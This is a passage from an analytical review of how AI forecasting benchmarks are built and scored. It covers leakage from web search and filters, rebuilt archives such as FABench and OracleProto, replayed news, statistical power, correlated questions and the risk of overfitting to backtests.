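Search helped every model in every setting. The archive alone added 2.7 points on average, about four fifths of the 3.4-point gain from using both sources. Nothing in the archive dates from after 1 July, so leaked text cannot explain that part of the gain.

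Models that read more pages per question tended to gain more from search, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the eight models. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score without search, but it opened less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. Eight models is a small sample, and the ones that read more may differ in other ways.

Having both sources was no better than having one. Wang and colleagues compared the three search settings question by question, and the forecast with both sources ranked first, second and third about equally often. Another run with the same information would produce the same pattern, so the models do not seem to pick out the better source.

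### What the similar scores reveal about leakage

Only the screened web could leak answers, so comparing it with the archive tests the screening. On the 233 questions that every model answered in all four settings, the web led by an average of 0.9 points (95% interval 0.1 to 1.8), or about 0.008 in Brier score. In Cole and colleagues' test, search results filtered only by date improved the score by 0.052. If FABench's reviewer had missed leaked answers on a similar scale, the web's lead should have been several times larger.

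The web's lead over the archive also did not grow with the number of page reviews. DeepSeek's searches resulted in eight times as many page reviews per question as Claude Opus 5.5's, but the web's lead was 0.90 points for DeepSeek and 0.88 for Claude. The uncertainty on each figure is over a point, so this is only mild evidence.

Wang and colleagues conclude that missed leaks account for at most the web's small lead. That is true only if clean web pages are at least as useful as the archive. If clean pages instead led to scores one point lower, because the reviewer discards so many, leaks could be adding almost two points and the observed scores would be the same. On sports questions the screened web did score 1.8 points below the archive, though with only 17 questions that could be chance.

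The web had its largest leads in culture (4.2 points), health (3.9) and technology (3.0). Wang and colleagues explain that these questions often ask whether an announced release or approval will happen on time, and that company and regulator pages have the decisive information. This is plausible, but publishers also update these pages after the event, which could explain the leads too. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

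Some individual errors suggest that the screening worked. For example, the models were asked whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. They gave this a probability between 72% and 99% in every setting because industry forecasts were well above that threshold. The film took $43.1 million. Film sites would have reported this widely within days, and a model with access to those reports would not have given such a high probability.

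The web made forecasts worse on another question, whether India's space agency would launch Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test flight, by 15 September. The flight did not launch in time. No model gave it more than a 40% chance with the archive, but four models gave it 50 to 75% with the web. Two of them cited a launch window relayed on social media and gave it more weight than newer guidance from the head of the programme, who expected the flight at the end of 2026 or later.

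Memory leakage and question-set leakage affect all four settings, so comparing the settings cannot detect them. As a check on memory, Wang and colleagues point out that the best model without search, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 55. That score rules out wide knowledge of the outcomes, but the model could still have known some of them. Its training cutoff of June 2026 is the latest of those listed and falls right before the forecast date. Under the stricter rule that counts from the release date, only Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would qualify.

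Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents could see outcomes while writing questions. These agents wrote between 56 and 77 of the 254 agent-written questions, depending on how many of the health questions were theirs. In their table of benchmarks, Wang and colleagues give FABench full marks for choosing questions without knowledge of the outcome, with a note referring readers to the exceptions. The visible outcomes did not make the questions easy, since culture and weather, two of the affected topics, had the lowest average scores, 49.1 and 49.8. But a writer who knows the outcomes may prefer surprising ones, which would make the models look worse than they are.

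### FABench on market questions and at another date

The comparison with people uses 54 questions linked to Polymarket. Wang and colleagues took 33 of them directly from the site, with experts making the final selection, and matched the other 21 to a market on the same event. Only two of those 21 have exactly the same rules as their market.

Without search, all eight models scored between 1.8 and 10.8 points below the market price. With both sources, six of the eight scored between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above it. The models could not open prediction-market sites, so copying the price is less of a concern than in the live tests. However, a news article that quotes the odds could still pass the review.

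With 54 questions, a lead of 2.7 points could easily be luck. The comparison of two settings for GPT-6 Astra, on 233 questions, has a margin of error of about plus or minus one point. With 54 questions, the margin would be about twice as wide (√(233/54) ≈ 2.1). It is probably wider still for a comparison with the market, because a model's forecasts probably differ more from the market's than from its own in another setting. The result suggests that the model was about as accurate as these markets, many of which had little money in them.

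An earlier run with a forecast date of 1 March 2026 gave weaker results. On 300 Polymarket questions, the archive improved three models' scores by 0.5 to 2.3 points. On 232 questions written by agents, it lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 54.1 to 52.6 and changed the scores of two smaller models by half a point or less. The models could make only 20 tool calls on the agent-written questions, compared with 100 in the July set, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the finding that search helps every model comes from a single forecast date.

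### A filter that knows the answer

Chai and colleagues put their filter between the forecasting agent and the live web. Kimi K2.5 checks the search results, and GPT-5.2 checks the pages the agent opens. Both models get the question, the forecast date and the correct answer. They remove anything that states or strongly implies the answer, and anything with a date after t0.

Knowing the answer makes some leaks easier to catch. One question asked for the highest price of Apple shares on 23 January 2026. A page of historical prices has an old URL and no single date, but its table grows every day. A filter given the answer, $249.41, can search the page for that number, while a reviewer without the answer has to notice that the table continues past the forecast date.

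The test used 61 resolved questions from the live benchmark FutureX. Scores run from 0 to 100, and harder questions count for more:

| Model | No search | Filtered web | Unfiltered web |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.4 | 35.0 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 33.1 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5 | 11.8 | 30.9 | 67.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1 | 27.1 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 | 22.8 | 47.8 |

The filter lowered scores by 25 to 37 points. On the Apple question, GPT-5.4 gave $249.41 in all three unfiltered runs. With the filter, it gave $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40, which look like real forecasts. The low scores without search suggest that the models had memorized few of the outcomes, although Chai and colleagues did not exclude questions by training cutoff.

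To validate the filter, they took 150 of its decisions on search results and 150 on full pages from one run with GPT-5.4. They labelled each case without looking at what the filter had decided:

| | Leaks blocked | Leaks missed | Safe items blocked | Safe items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 24 | 2 | 4 | 120 |
| Full pages | 41 | 0 | 14 | 95 |

Catching all 41 leaks is a good result, but a filter that misses 7% of leaks would also do that about one time in twenty. The paper does not state whether people or a model did the labelling.

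One of the two missed leaks concerned the top film on a US box-office chart in March 2026. A search result had a publication date of April 2019, but its snippet named *Hoppers*, the correct answer, as the top film of mid-March 2026.

A quarter of the blocked pages were safe, so part of the fall in scores comes from losing legitimate evidence. This is worse than ordinary over-blocking because the losses depend on the answer. One question was whether the film *Bugonia* would get an Oscar nomination for Best Picture. Two days before the announcement, *Variety* published predictions that included it. *Bugonia* was nominated, and the filter blocked the article for "strongly implying" the answer. If the film had not been nominated, the same article would have pointed to the wrong answer, and that reason for blocking it would not have applied.

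The filter therefore tends to remove predictions that came true and keep those that failed. Suppose ten articles preview an event and seven favour the eventual outcome. If the filter blocks two of those seven, the agent reads five articles that favour the outcome and three that don't, so the evidence for it looks weaker than it was at t0. This handicaps a model that makes sensible use of published predictions more than one that ignores them.

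This bias could also help a model, because the agent sees a notice that access is restricted when it opens a blocked page. If articles predicting one winner are repeatedly blocked while articles predicting another open normally, the agent could infer which prediction was right. Chai and colleagues report no case of this.

They prefer over-blocking because a missed leak ends the forecasting task, while a blocked page only makes the agent search longer. For *Bugonia*, the agent found similar predictions elsewhere. This defence is fair when many sources carry the same information, but the filter also checks those sources and can block them for the same reason.

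A reviewer that does not know the answer avoids this bias but cannot avoid the one Paleka and colleagues described, which comes from discarding updated articles.

The two projects also treat unclear dates differently. When Chai and colleagues asked for the closing value of Japan's Nikkei index on 23 January, an undated LinkedIn post with another day's value was not filtered out. GPT-5.4 answered with that value, 54,110.50, which was off by 264 points. FABench's reviewer is meant to withhold such a page, but this also excludes legitimate pages with unclear dates.

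### A stricter blind filter

In OracleProto, Ma and colleagues also use a filter that is given neither the question nor the answer. They took 300 resolved questions from FutureX and set each forecast date to the day before the question resolved. The earliest forecast date is 11 March 2026, one day after the latest cutoff they recorded for any of their 15 models, so every question is admissible for every model. They tested 27 configurations of these models, counting different reasoning settings separately, and each configuration answered every question three times.

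A model can make four searches with five results each through the search service Tavily, which limits them by date. A small Qwen model then reads every result and drops any that mentions something after the forecast date. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues ran four models with and without this second step. The scores again run from 0 to 100, with random guessing at about 34:

| Model | No search | Date limit and filter | Date limit only |
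|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Removing the filter raised the scores by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11 points between the best and worst of the 27 configurations in the main test. A careless date limit can therefore affect scores more than the choice of model does. It can also hide differences between models. The four scores lie within 4.7 points of each other with the filter and within 1.4 without it.

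The fall in scores reflects more than the removal of leakage. OracleProto's filter kept only 40 to 43% of the results, while FABench's reviewer kept 84% of pages. Much of this difference probably comes from the instructions, which also require OracleProto's filter to drop scheduled events and speculation about dates after t0. It therefore removes election previews and release calendars that any forecaster could have read. These removals do not depend on the answer, but they make the task harder than real forecasting.

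The filter also makes obvious mistakes. When a model searched for the nominees for a 2026 Hugo Award, the filter removed a page from September 2025 because it misdated the page to after April 2026.

Ma and colleagues checked their filter more thoroughly than the other two teams. They had GPT 6.1 Sol examine 10,000 search results that had passed the filter, and it found events from after the forecast date in 137 of them, or 1.37%. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 that GPT had cleared. A model that uses all four searches gets about eight results after filtering, so roughly one attempt in ten would include a leak of some kind if the leaks were spread evenly (1 − 0.9863⁸ ≈ 0.10).

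No filter can fix a question whose answer is already public on the forecast date. For one question about a race in Monaco, a report of the race was dated the last permitted day. Ma and colleagues kept the question because removing questions after seeing the models' answers could bias the results. The benchmark also leaves only one day between forecast and resolution, so it provides little evidence about forecasting further ahead. Models choose answers without giving probabilities, so the benchmark cannot test whether their confidence is justified.

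### Replaying three months of news

*FutureSim* replays 88 days of news to agents, which can revise their forecasts every day. The replay starts on 24 December 2025 with 7.12 million articles from Common Crawl's news archive and adds another 244,000 over the 88 days. All 330 questions are open from the first day and resolve between January and March. Each time an agent moves to the next day, the software adds that day's articles and reveals the answers to any newly resolved questions.

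The researchers first tried the search service Brave with a date limit. In a replay of 30 January, an agent searched for favourites in the women's Olympic downhill. Brave returned a fan wiki page dated 9 January that listed all three medallists from the race on 8 February. The team then switched to its own archive. The model that helps rank the articles finished training in mid-2025, so its training included no information about which topics became important in 2026.

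It is unclear whether the replay makes an article available from its capture date or its publication date. If it uses the publication date, the article could include news that the publisher added between publication and capture. Crawlers usually capture news quickly, so this should rarely matter.

Questions ask for a name or another short answer, and an agent may spread its probability over five options. The score subtracts the squared errors from 1:

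score = 1 − Σ(p − y)²

Here y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other option. If an agent assigns 55% to the team that wins the Super Bowl and 25% and 10% to two other teams, it scores 1 − 0.45² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725. Making no forecast scores 0, and assigning 100% to a wrong answer scores −1.

The best agent, GPT-5.5, ranked the right answer first on 25% of the questions. The open-weight models scored below zero in their standard software, so they would have done better by not answering.

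The scores are low partly because the researchers removed any question that models could answer confidently with news up to June 2025, which excluded easy forecasts that a normal question set would contain. The questions also come from articles that report the outcome, so question-set leakage remains possible, and an agent sees the wording of a March question in December.

The replay is most useful for studying how agents revise forecasts. When GPT-5.5 answered each question afresh on the day before it resolved, its accuracy was 31%, compared with 25% in the replay, where it could read the same news. When no new articles arrived, accuracy was 18%. The agent therefore benefits from new information but does not make full use of it.

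In another experiment, all the agents started from the forecasts of the weakest one. None of their scores got back above zero in three months, even though the agents repeatedly saw during the replay how badly those forecasts scored. Old forecasts seem to hold the agents back, and a test with one forecast per question cannot detect this effect.

### Markets that Reddit already understood

Hindcast, by Ye and colleagues, replays 216 Polymarket questions against an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. The forecast date is the day before the market closes, or 31 January 2026 if the market closes after the archive ends.

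The model sees only posts from before t0, but their votes can still reflect later events. Ye and colleagues kept only posts and comments with a score of at least 5, and required posts to have at least three comments. A post from the day before t0 must have received some of those votes after t0, possibly because events had proved it right. The paper does not address this, and the effect is probably small for older posts.

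The choice of markets is a bigger problem. Ye and colleagues started with 3,427 resolved markets and used a language model with access to the outcomes to search Reddit for evidence on both sides. They kept only markets where the posts strongly supported the side that won. They reasoned that a market never discussed on Reddit cannot test a model's use of Reddit. But like PROPHET's news filter, the rule also removes markets where the posts supported the losing side, which favours a model that relies on Reddit.

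They then balanced the outcomes, reducing the share of markets that resolved No from 83% in the original pool to 51% in the final set. The benchmark therefore penalises forecasters for knowing how rarely such events happen. Someone who forecast 17% for every market would score about 0.14 on the original pool but 0.35 on the final set, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get there by always forecasting 50%.

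Access to Reddit improved the Brier score of eight of the nine small and mid-sized open models tested. Qwen3-32B improved the most, from 0.234 to 0.179. Given how Ye and colleagues chose the markets, this is weak evidence that Reddit helps forecasters in general.

Searching Reddit still made forecasts worse on some topics. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would reach number one, and nearly all resolved No. Without search, the models usually predicted this correctly. With search, they treated fans' excitement as evidence, and the number of correct entertainment forecasts across eight models fell by 31, while the number of correct sports forecasts rose by 16.

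Ye and colleagues designed Hindcast to compare each forecast with the market price at the same moment. Their results tables omit the market's score, so it is unknown whether any of the nine models forecast nearly as well as the traders.

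## Speed, cost, sample size and agreement between the designs

Backtests are fast, but each way of building one has a different drawback. The table compares the four designs, with one or two example tests of each.

| | Live test | Date-filtered web search | Pages or results saved in advance | Archive rebuilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Metaculus, spring 2026 | Audit by El Lahib and colleagues | BTF-3; ForecastGym | FABench |
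| Questions | 297 | 393 | 2,386; 150 | 287 |
| Time to a score | Months | Hours | As long as a live test at first, then hours | Hours |
| Cost beyond the model's own work | The wait, and any human panel | Searches | Collecting the evidence: about $130 for ForecastGym | Screening web pages: about $1,200 for all runs |
| Exact repetition | Impossible | Impossible, because results change | ForecastGym: yes. BTF-3: page contents only | Archive: yes. Web half: no |
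| Memory leakage | None | If the cutoff is after t0 | If the cutoff is after t0 | If the cutoff is after t0 |
| Retrieval leakage | No outcomes, but models can copy prices | Severe | None in the page text | None in the archive, some risk in the web half |
| Ranking leakage | None | Likely | BTF-3: possible. ForecastGym: none | None in the archive, possible in the web half |
| Question-set leakage | None, but early results lean towards Yes | Depends on the question set | None if the questions also came first | Possible |
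| Longest horizon | Any, with an equal wait | Time since the cutoff | Time since the cutoff or since collection, whichever is shorter | Time since the cutoff |

### A score in hours

A score that arrives slowly is also hard to interpret, as FutureSearch points out. Suppose a team changes its bot's prompt before a live season of a few hundred questions. By the time the scores arrive, the news, the mix of questions and the competing bots have all changed, and nobody can rerun the last season with the old prompt.

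Developers can test a change on BTF-3's roughly 1,900 questions within hours, using the same questions and stored pages as for every earlier change. Each forecast costs about $1 with a leading model, so one pass costs about $2,000. The newest models at maximum effort cost more than $3 per forecast, or over $6,000 per pass, so FutureSearch left them out of its comparison. Liptay and colleagues report that costs on the previous edition ranged from $0.14 per question for Grok to $1.68 for FutureSearch's own system.

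At $1 a question, entering a live season of 297 questions costs about $300. The backtest costs more because it has more questions, but it saves time and allows a controlled comparison.

A rebuilt archive is about as fast. Wang and colleagues logged 584 forecasts in six hours. At that rate, one model would finish FABench's 287 questions in about three hours. Searching, reading pages and waiting took 83% of the working time, so a faster model would save little. Their system stores each screening decision, so a page doesn't have to be screened again when a later model opens it.

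### How many questions it takes to tell two systems apart

FutureSearch's system led Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.010 on 1,810 shared questions, with a 95% interval of about ±0.003. The width of that interval shows how much the score difference varies from one question to the next. Its standard deviation is

s = half-width × √n / 1.96 = 0.003 × √1,810 / 1.96 ≈ 0.065

To have an 80% chance of finding a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs

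n = (2.8 × s / d)²

questions. For a difference of 0.01, that is about 330.

Other pairs of systems need more questions. Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro the same research summaries and prompt, and the newer model did better by 0.009 (interval 0.002 to 0.016) on 1,417 questions. The interval's half-width of 0.007 implies a standard deviation of about 0.13, so detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 1,400 questions. The standard deviation may be larger here because the Gemini comparison used single forecasts, while FutureSearch's system combines several runs, which smooths out random variation.

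These are calculations from published intervals, and they assume that the questions are independent. They give a range for the smallest difference that each test would detect 80% of the time:

| Test | Questions | If s = 0.065 | If s = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTF-3, shared questions | 1,810 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| BTF-2 | 1,417 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Metaculus, spring season | 297 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| FABench | 287 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
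| ForecastGym | 144 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Metaculus, questions shared with the Pros | 99 | 0.018 | 0.037 |
| FABench, market-linked questions | 54 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

Metaculus uses a different score, so its rows show what a Brier comparison with the same number of questions could detect. Dominus counted 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters on ForecastBench, which would put that comparison near the bottom of the table. The comparison is even weaker than its size suggests, because newer models answered different questions.

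Pairing, or testing both systems on the same questions, keeps these sample sizes manageable. On BTF-3's yes-or-no questions, a single system's Brier score has a standard deviation of about 0.2 per question. Detecting a difference of 0.01 between two systems tested on separate questions would take about 6,000 questions per system. We can therefore learn little from comparing a bot's score this season with its score last season.

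Some published claims concern differences too small for their question sets to detect reliably. Liptay and colleagues write that BTF-2 "detects accuracy differences of 0.004". In their comparison of FutureSearch's system with an average of four agent runs, the interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.011. With an interval that wide, a true difference of 0.004 would reach significance only about 40% of the time. The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting rested on 177 questions, on which the model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. That difference of 0.0018 is less than a seventh of the smallest difference that 177 questions could reliably detect, even with the smaller standard deviation.

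Adding more questions is not always useful. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differ by 0.0005 on BTF-3, a difference too small to matter to more than a few people, and confirming it would take about 130,000 questions.

A few large errors can also determine an average. When FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, Anthropic's agent software beat FutureSearch's own on 51% of the questions but had a worse average because its bad misses were larger. In a test with a few dozen questions, one or two such misses could determine the winner.

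### When many questions depend on one event

The arithmetic above treats every question as separate evidence, but questions asked at the same time often depend on the same events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and the economy in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the November 2024 presidential election.

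They use a toy model to show how this rewards bold bets. Someone secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, every question in the test has a two-thirds chance of resolving Yes, and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. Before the flip is known, the honest forecast for each question is 50%. One bold forecaster assumes heads and always says two-thirds, while another assumes tails and always says one-third. Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic score, but the Brier score gives the same ordering:

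| Forecaster | Secret coin lands heads | Secret coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always two-thirds | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| Always one-third | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Under a strictly proper score, honest forecasts get the best expected score, but a contest rewards the top rank. The honest forecaster has the best average but, with enough questions, never comes first. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had structured his answers to "maximize my probability of winning".

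Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models bet this way, but scores can mislead even if no model does so deliberately. If many models lean in different directions on a shared event, the top-ranked model will probably be one that happened to lean the right way, and its score will overstate its skill.

Shared events also shrink the effective sample. If the score differences on any two questions have an average correlation r, then n questions carry about as much information as

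effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. In the toy model, r is 1/9 when a bold forecaster is compared with the honest one. A test with 300 questions is then worth about 9 independent questions, and no number of additional questions at the same date can raise that above 9. Spreading the same 300 questions over ten forecast dates, each with its own secret coin, makes them worth about 71.

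Using several dates also makes bold bets less likely to succeed. Compared with the honest forecaster, the one that always assumes heads loses three times as much when wrong as it gains when right, so it does better overall only if the coin lands heads on more than three quarters of the dates. With many questions per date, the chance of that is 50% for one date, 19% for five and about 5% for ten.

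The toy model overstates the effect, since real questions don't all depend on one coin. If two systems treat the shared event in the same way, their errors on it will be similar and will largely cancel in a paired comparison. But even a small correlation matters in a large set. If r were 0.01, BTF-3's 2,386 questions would be equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones. Nobody seems to have measured r for these benchmarks, and the published intervals for BTF-2, BTF-3 and FABench come from resampling single questions, which treats the questions as independent. Intervals that accounted for the correlation would probably be wider.

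ForecastGym and FABench limit the most obvious overlap between questions. ForecastGym has at most one question per event, and FABench has at most two per war zone. But FABench also has questions about the earnings of 45 large American companies and the prices of 20 market instruments, all from the same date. A general fall in share prices would affect many of those answers at once.

Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate backtest periods and stress that the forecast date has to change too. If two sets of questions resolve in different months of 2025 but share a forecast date in September 2024, both depend on the same election. The training cutoff limits how many dates are available. For GPT-6 Astra, whose cutoff is April 2026, a researcher testing in early December can fit three separate two-month periods. One-month questions allow seven periods but test only short-range forecasts.

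### Whether backtests predict live results

A backtest is useful to a developer if the systems that do well on it also do well on open questions. Wildman and colleagues examined this with the first edition of Bench to the Future and concluded that replayed forecasts can give results "comparable" to those of forecasts made on the live internet while the questions were open. FutureSearch now makes the stronger claim that the replayed rankings "track" the live ones. But the comparison dates from June 2025 and used a much smaller edition, so it is weak evidence of how well BTF-3 ranks the models of late 2026.

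Alur and colleagues also tested their backtested system on 64 live markets that closed by late August 2025. It scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. They take this as a sign that leaked answers did not drive their backtest results. This is weak evidence by itself, because search would also help in a backtest with leaked answers. A better argument is that leaks should make search help more in the backtest than in the live test, but search improved the backtest score on ForecastBench questions by only about 0.01. This is still only mild support, because the two sets of questions differ a great deal.

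The most recent evidence comes from FutureSearch, which did most of its development on resolved questions. Its bot was first of 163 partway through Metaculus's summer tournament. It finished second, with a score 0.3% below the winner's, according to FutureSearch's leaderboard page. The bot also placed above the third-ranked human in the summer Metaculus Cup. A system tuned mainly on a backtest can therefore do very well on open questions, which would be unlikely if the backtest mostly rewarded exploiting leaks.

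These results concern one system, which the company chose to enter and report. They do not show that BTF-3 would rank twenty systems in the same order as a live test. Checking this would require running many systems live, replaying the same questions with pages saved at the time, and comparing the two rankings. Perfect agreement is unlikely, since even live rounds produce different rankings, as the changing MiniBench winners show.

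### Two verdicts on models and markets

FABench and ForecastGym came out within weeks of each other, and their results seem to conflict. Six of eight models with search came close to the market price or beat it on FABench. On ForecastGym, every model trailed the market price, the best ranked one by 4.6 Brier Index points.

Part of the conflict may be chance. By the arithmetic above, 54 questions can reliably reveal only differences of at least 0.025. The ranked models' deficits on ForecastGym, averaged over all the evidence states, were between 0.022 and 0.046, so FABench could have missed a deficit at the lower end of that range. Six models did about equally well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all were compared with the same 54 prices, and a few bad prices would make every model look better.

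The models also differed, with FABench including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 while ForecastGym's ranked models were mostly smaller and cheaper. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was in both tests and trailed the market by 0.044 on ForecastGym. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol also trailed the market there.

Almost all of the gap between the models and the market on ForecastGym came from subjects other than sports, including album sales, review scores and awards. On standard sports contracts, such as match winners and point totals, the models came within 0.004 of the market, even though betting markets on sports are hard to beat. Leaving out ForecastGym's many sports questions would therefore have made the conflict worse.

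The time left before the event probably matters more. ForecastGym's questions closed within 14 days, while FABench's had a median horizon of 62 days. Market prices scored 0.215 when ForecastGym's collection began and improved to 0.176 by the last evidence state, while the models' scores stayed roughly flat. At the end, the best-ranked model was about as accurate as the traders had been at the start. FABench compared models with prices at a single moment, usually long before the outcome, when traders had less of the news that comes out close to an event.

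FABench's market prices may also have been easier to beat, because many of its markets had little trading and some prices were forecasts of slightly different events.

Depth of research is another plausible cause. On FABench, with both sources available, DeepSeek made an average of 33 tool calls and read nine pages per question. On ForecastGym, it read excerpts collected by another model's queries and could not follow up. Tao and colleagues found that the models' average forecast was as well calibrated as the market but only about half as good at separating events that happened from those that didn't, as one would expect from forecasters who are suitably cautious but lack information. A mix of 80% market price and 20% model average scored 0.179, slightly worse than the price alone, so the models apparently had little information that the traders lacked.

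Leakage could have helped only on FABench, and it is unlikely to explain much there, because the archive alone produced most of the gain from search. Question selection is harder to rule out as a cause, because experts made the final choice of Polymarket questions after the markets had resolved.

Given these differences, the two results are compatible. ForecastGym is good evidence that models limited to collected excerpts trail traders in the last two weeks before an event. FABench suggests that agents with more freedom to research can match thinly traded markets a month or two ahead, but its sample is too small to establish this. Even for one model, the result can depend on which markets are chosen. OpenForecaster, the website of the FutureSim project, reports that GPT-5.5 was sometimes ahead of Polymarket on the Super Bowl winner, a market with $700 million in trading, but "dramatically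 worse" on the Grammys and a British local election.

### Tuning to the backtest

Because a backtest is fast, a team can run it many times and keep whatever changes raise the score, but some of those gains are luck. If a team tried twenty changes on BTF-3 and none had any real effect, then with intervals of ±0.003 the best-scoring change would still appear roughly 0.002 to 0.003 better than the old version. FutureSearch's lead over Claude Opus 5 on that benchmark is 0.005, so repeated selection could account for a good part of it. On a set of 300 questions, the best of twenty such changes would appear 0.005 to 0.007 better.

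A larger question set reduces this kind of luck, but developers can still fit a system to one period or style of question. For example, a developer who sees that most questions in a set resolve No may make the agent more sceptical. This improves its forecasts if future questions have the same mix, but can make them worse otherwise. Rescaling a model's probabilities carries the same risk. In the 2024 superhuman claim, the model scored 0.0999 before rescaling, worse than the crowd's 0.0952, and beat the crowd only after rescaling.

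Teams can guard against this by tuning on one set of forecast dates and testing on later ones. The later set loses its value if the team tests on it repeatedly, because each test is another chance to pick a version that scored well by luck. FutureSearch adds new questions to its benchmark as they resolve, but still uses live tournaments as the final test.

A live tournament can show whether many changes together have improved forecasts, but it usually has too few questions to show the effect of any single change. A season of 297 questions would usually be too short to detect a true improvement of 0.01, though it could confirm an improvement of 0.03 from a year's work. Entering many versions reintroduces the selection problem, because the best version's score will be partly due to luck even on open questions.

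Paleka and colleagues would also have the finished system trade on prediction markets for profit. FutureSearch considers profit a weak measure of forecasting skill because it also depends on the size and timing of bets, on fees and on what the other traders know. Tao and colleagues' simulated trades support this view. GPT-5.6 Terra made 231 trades, held each to settlement and lost an average of 5.7 cents per dollar staked. The 95% interval ran from a loss of 28.7 cents to a gain of 19.1 cents, which is too wide to show whether the model would lose money, even though its Brier score was clearly worse than the market's.
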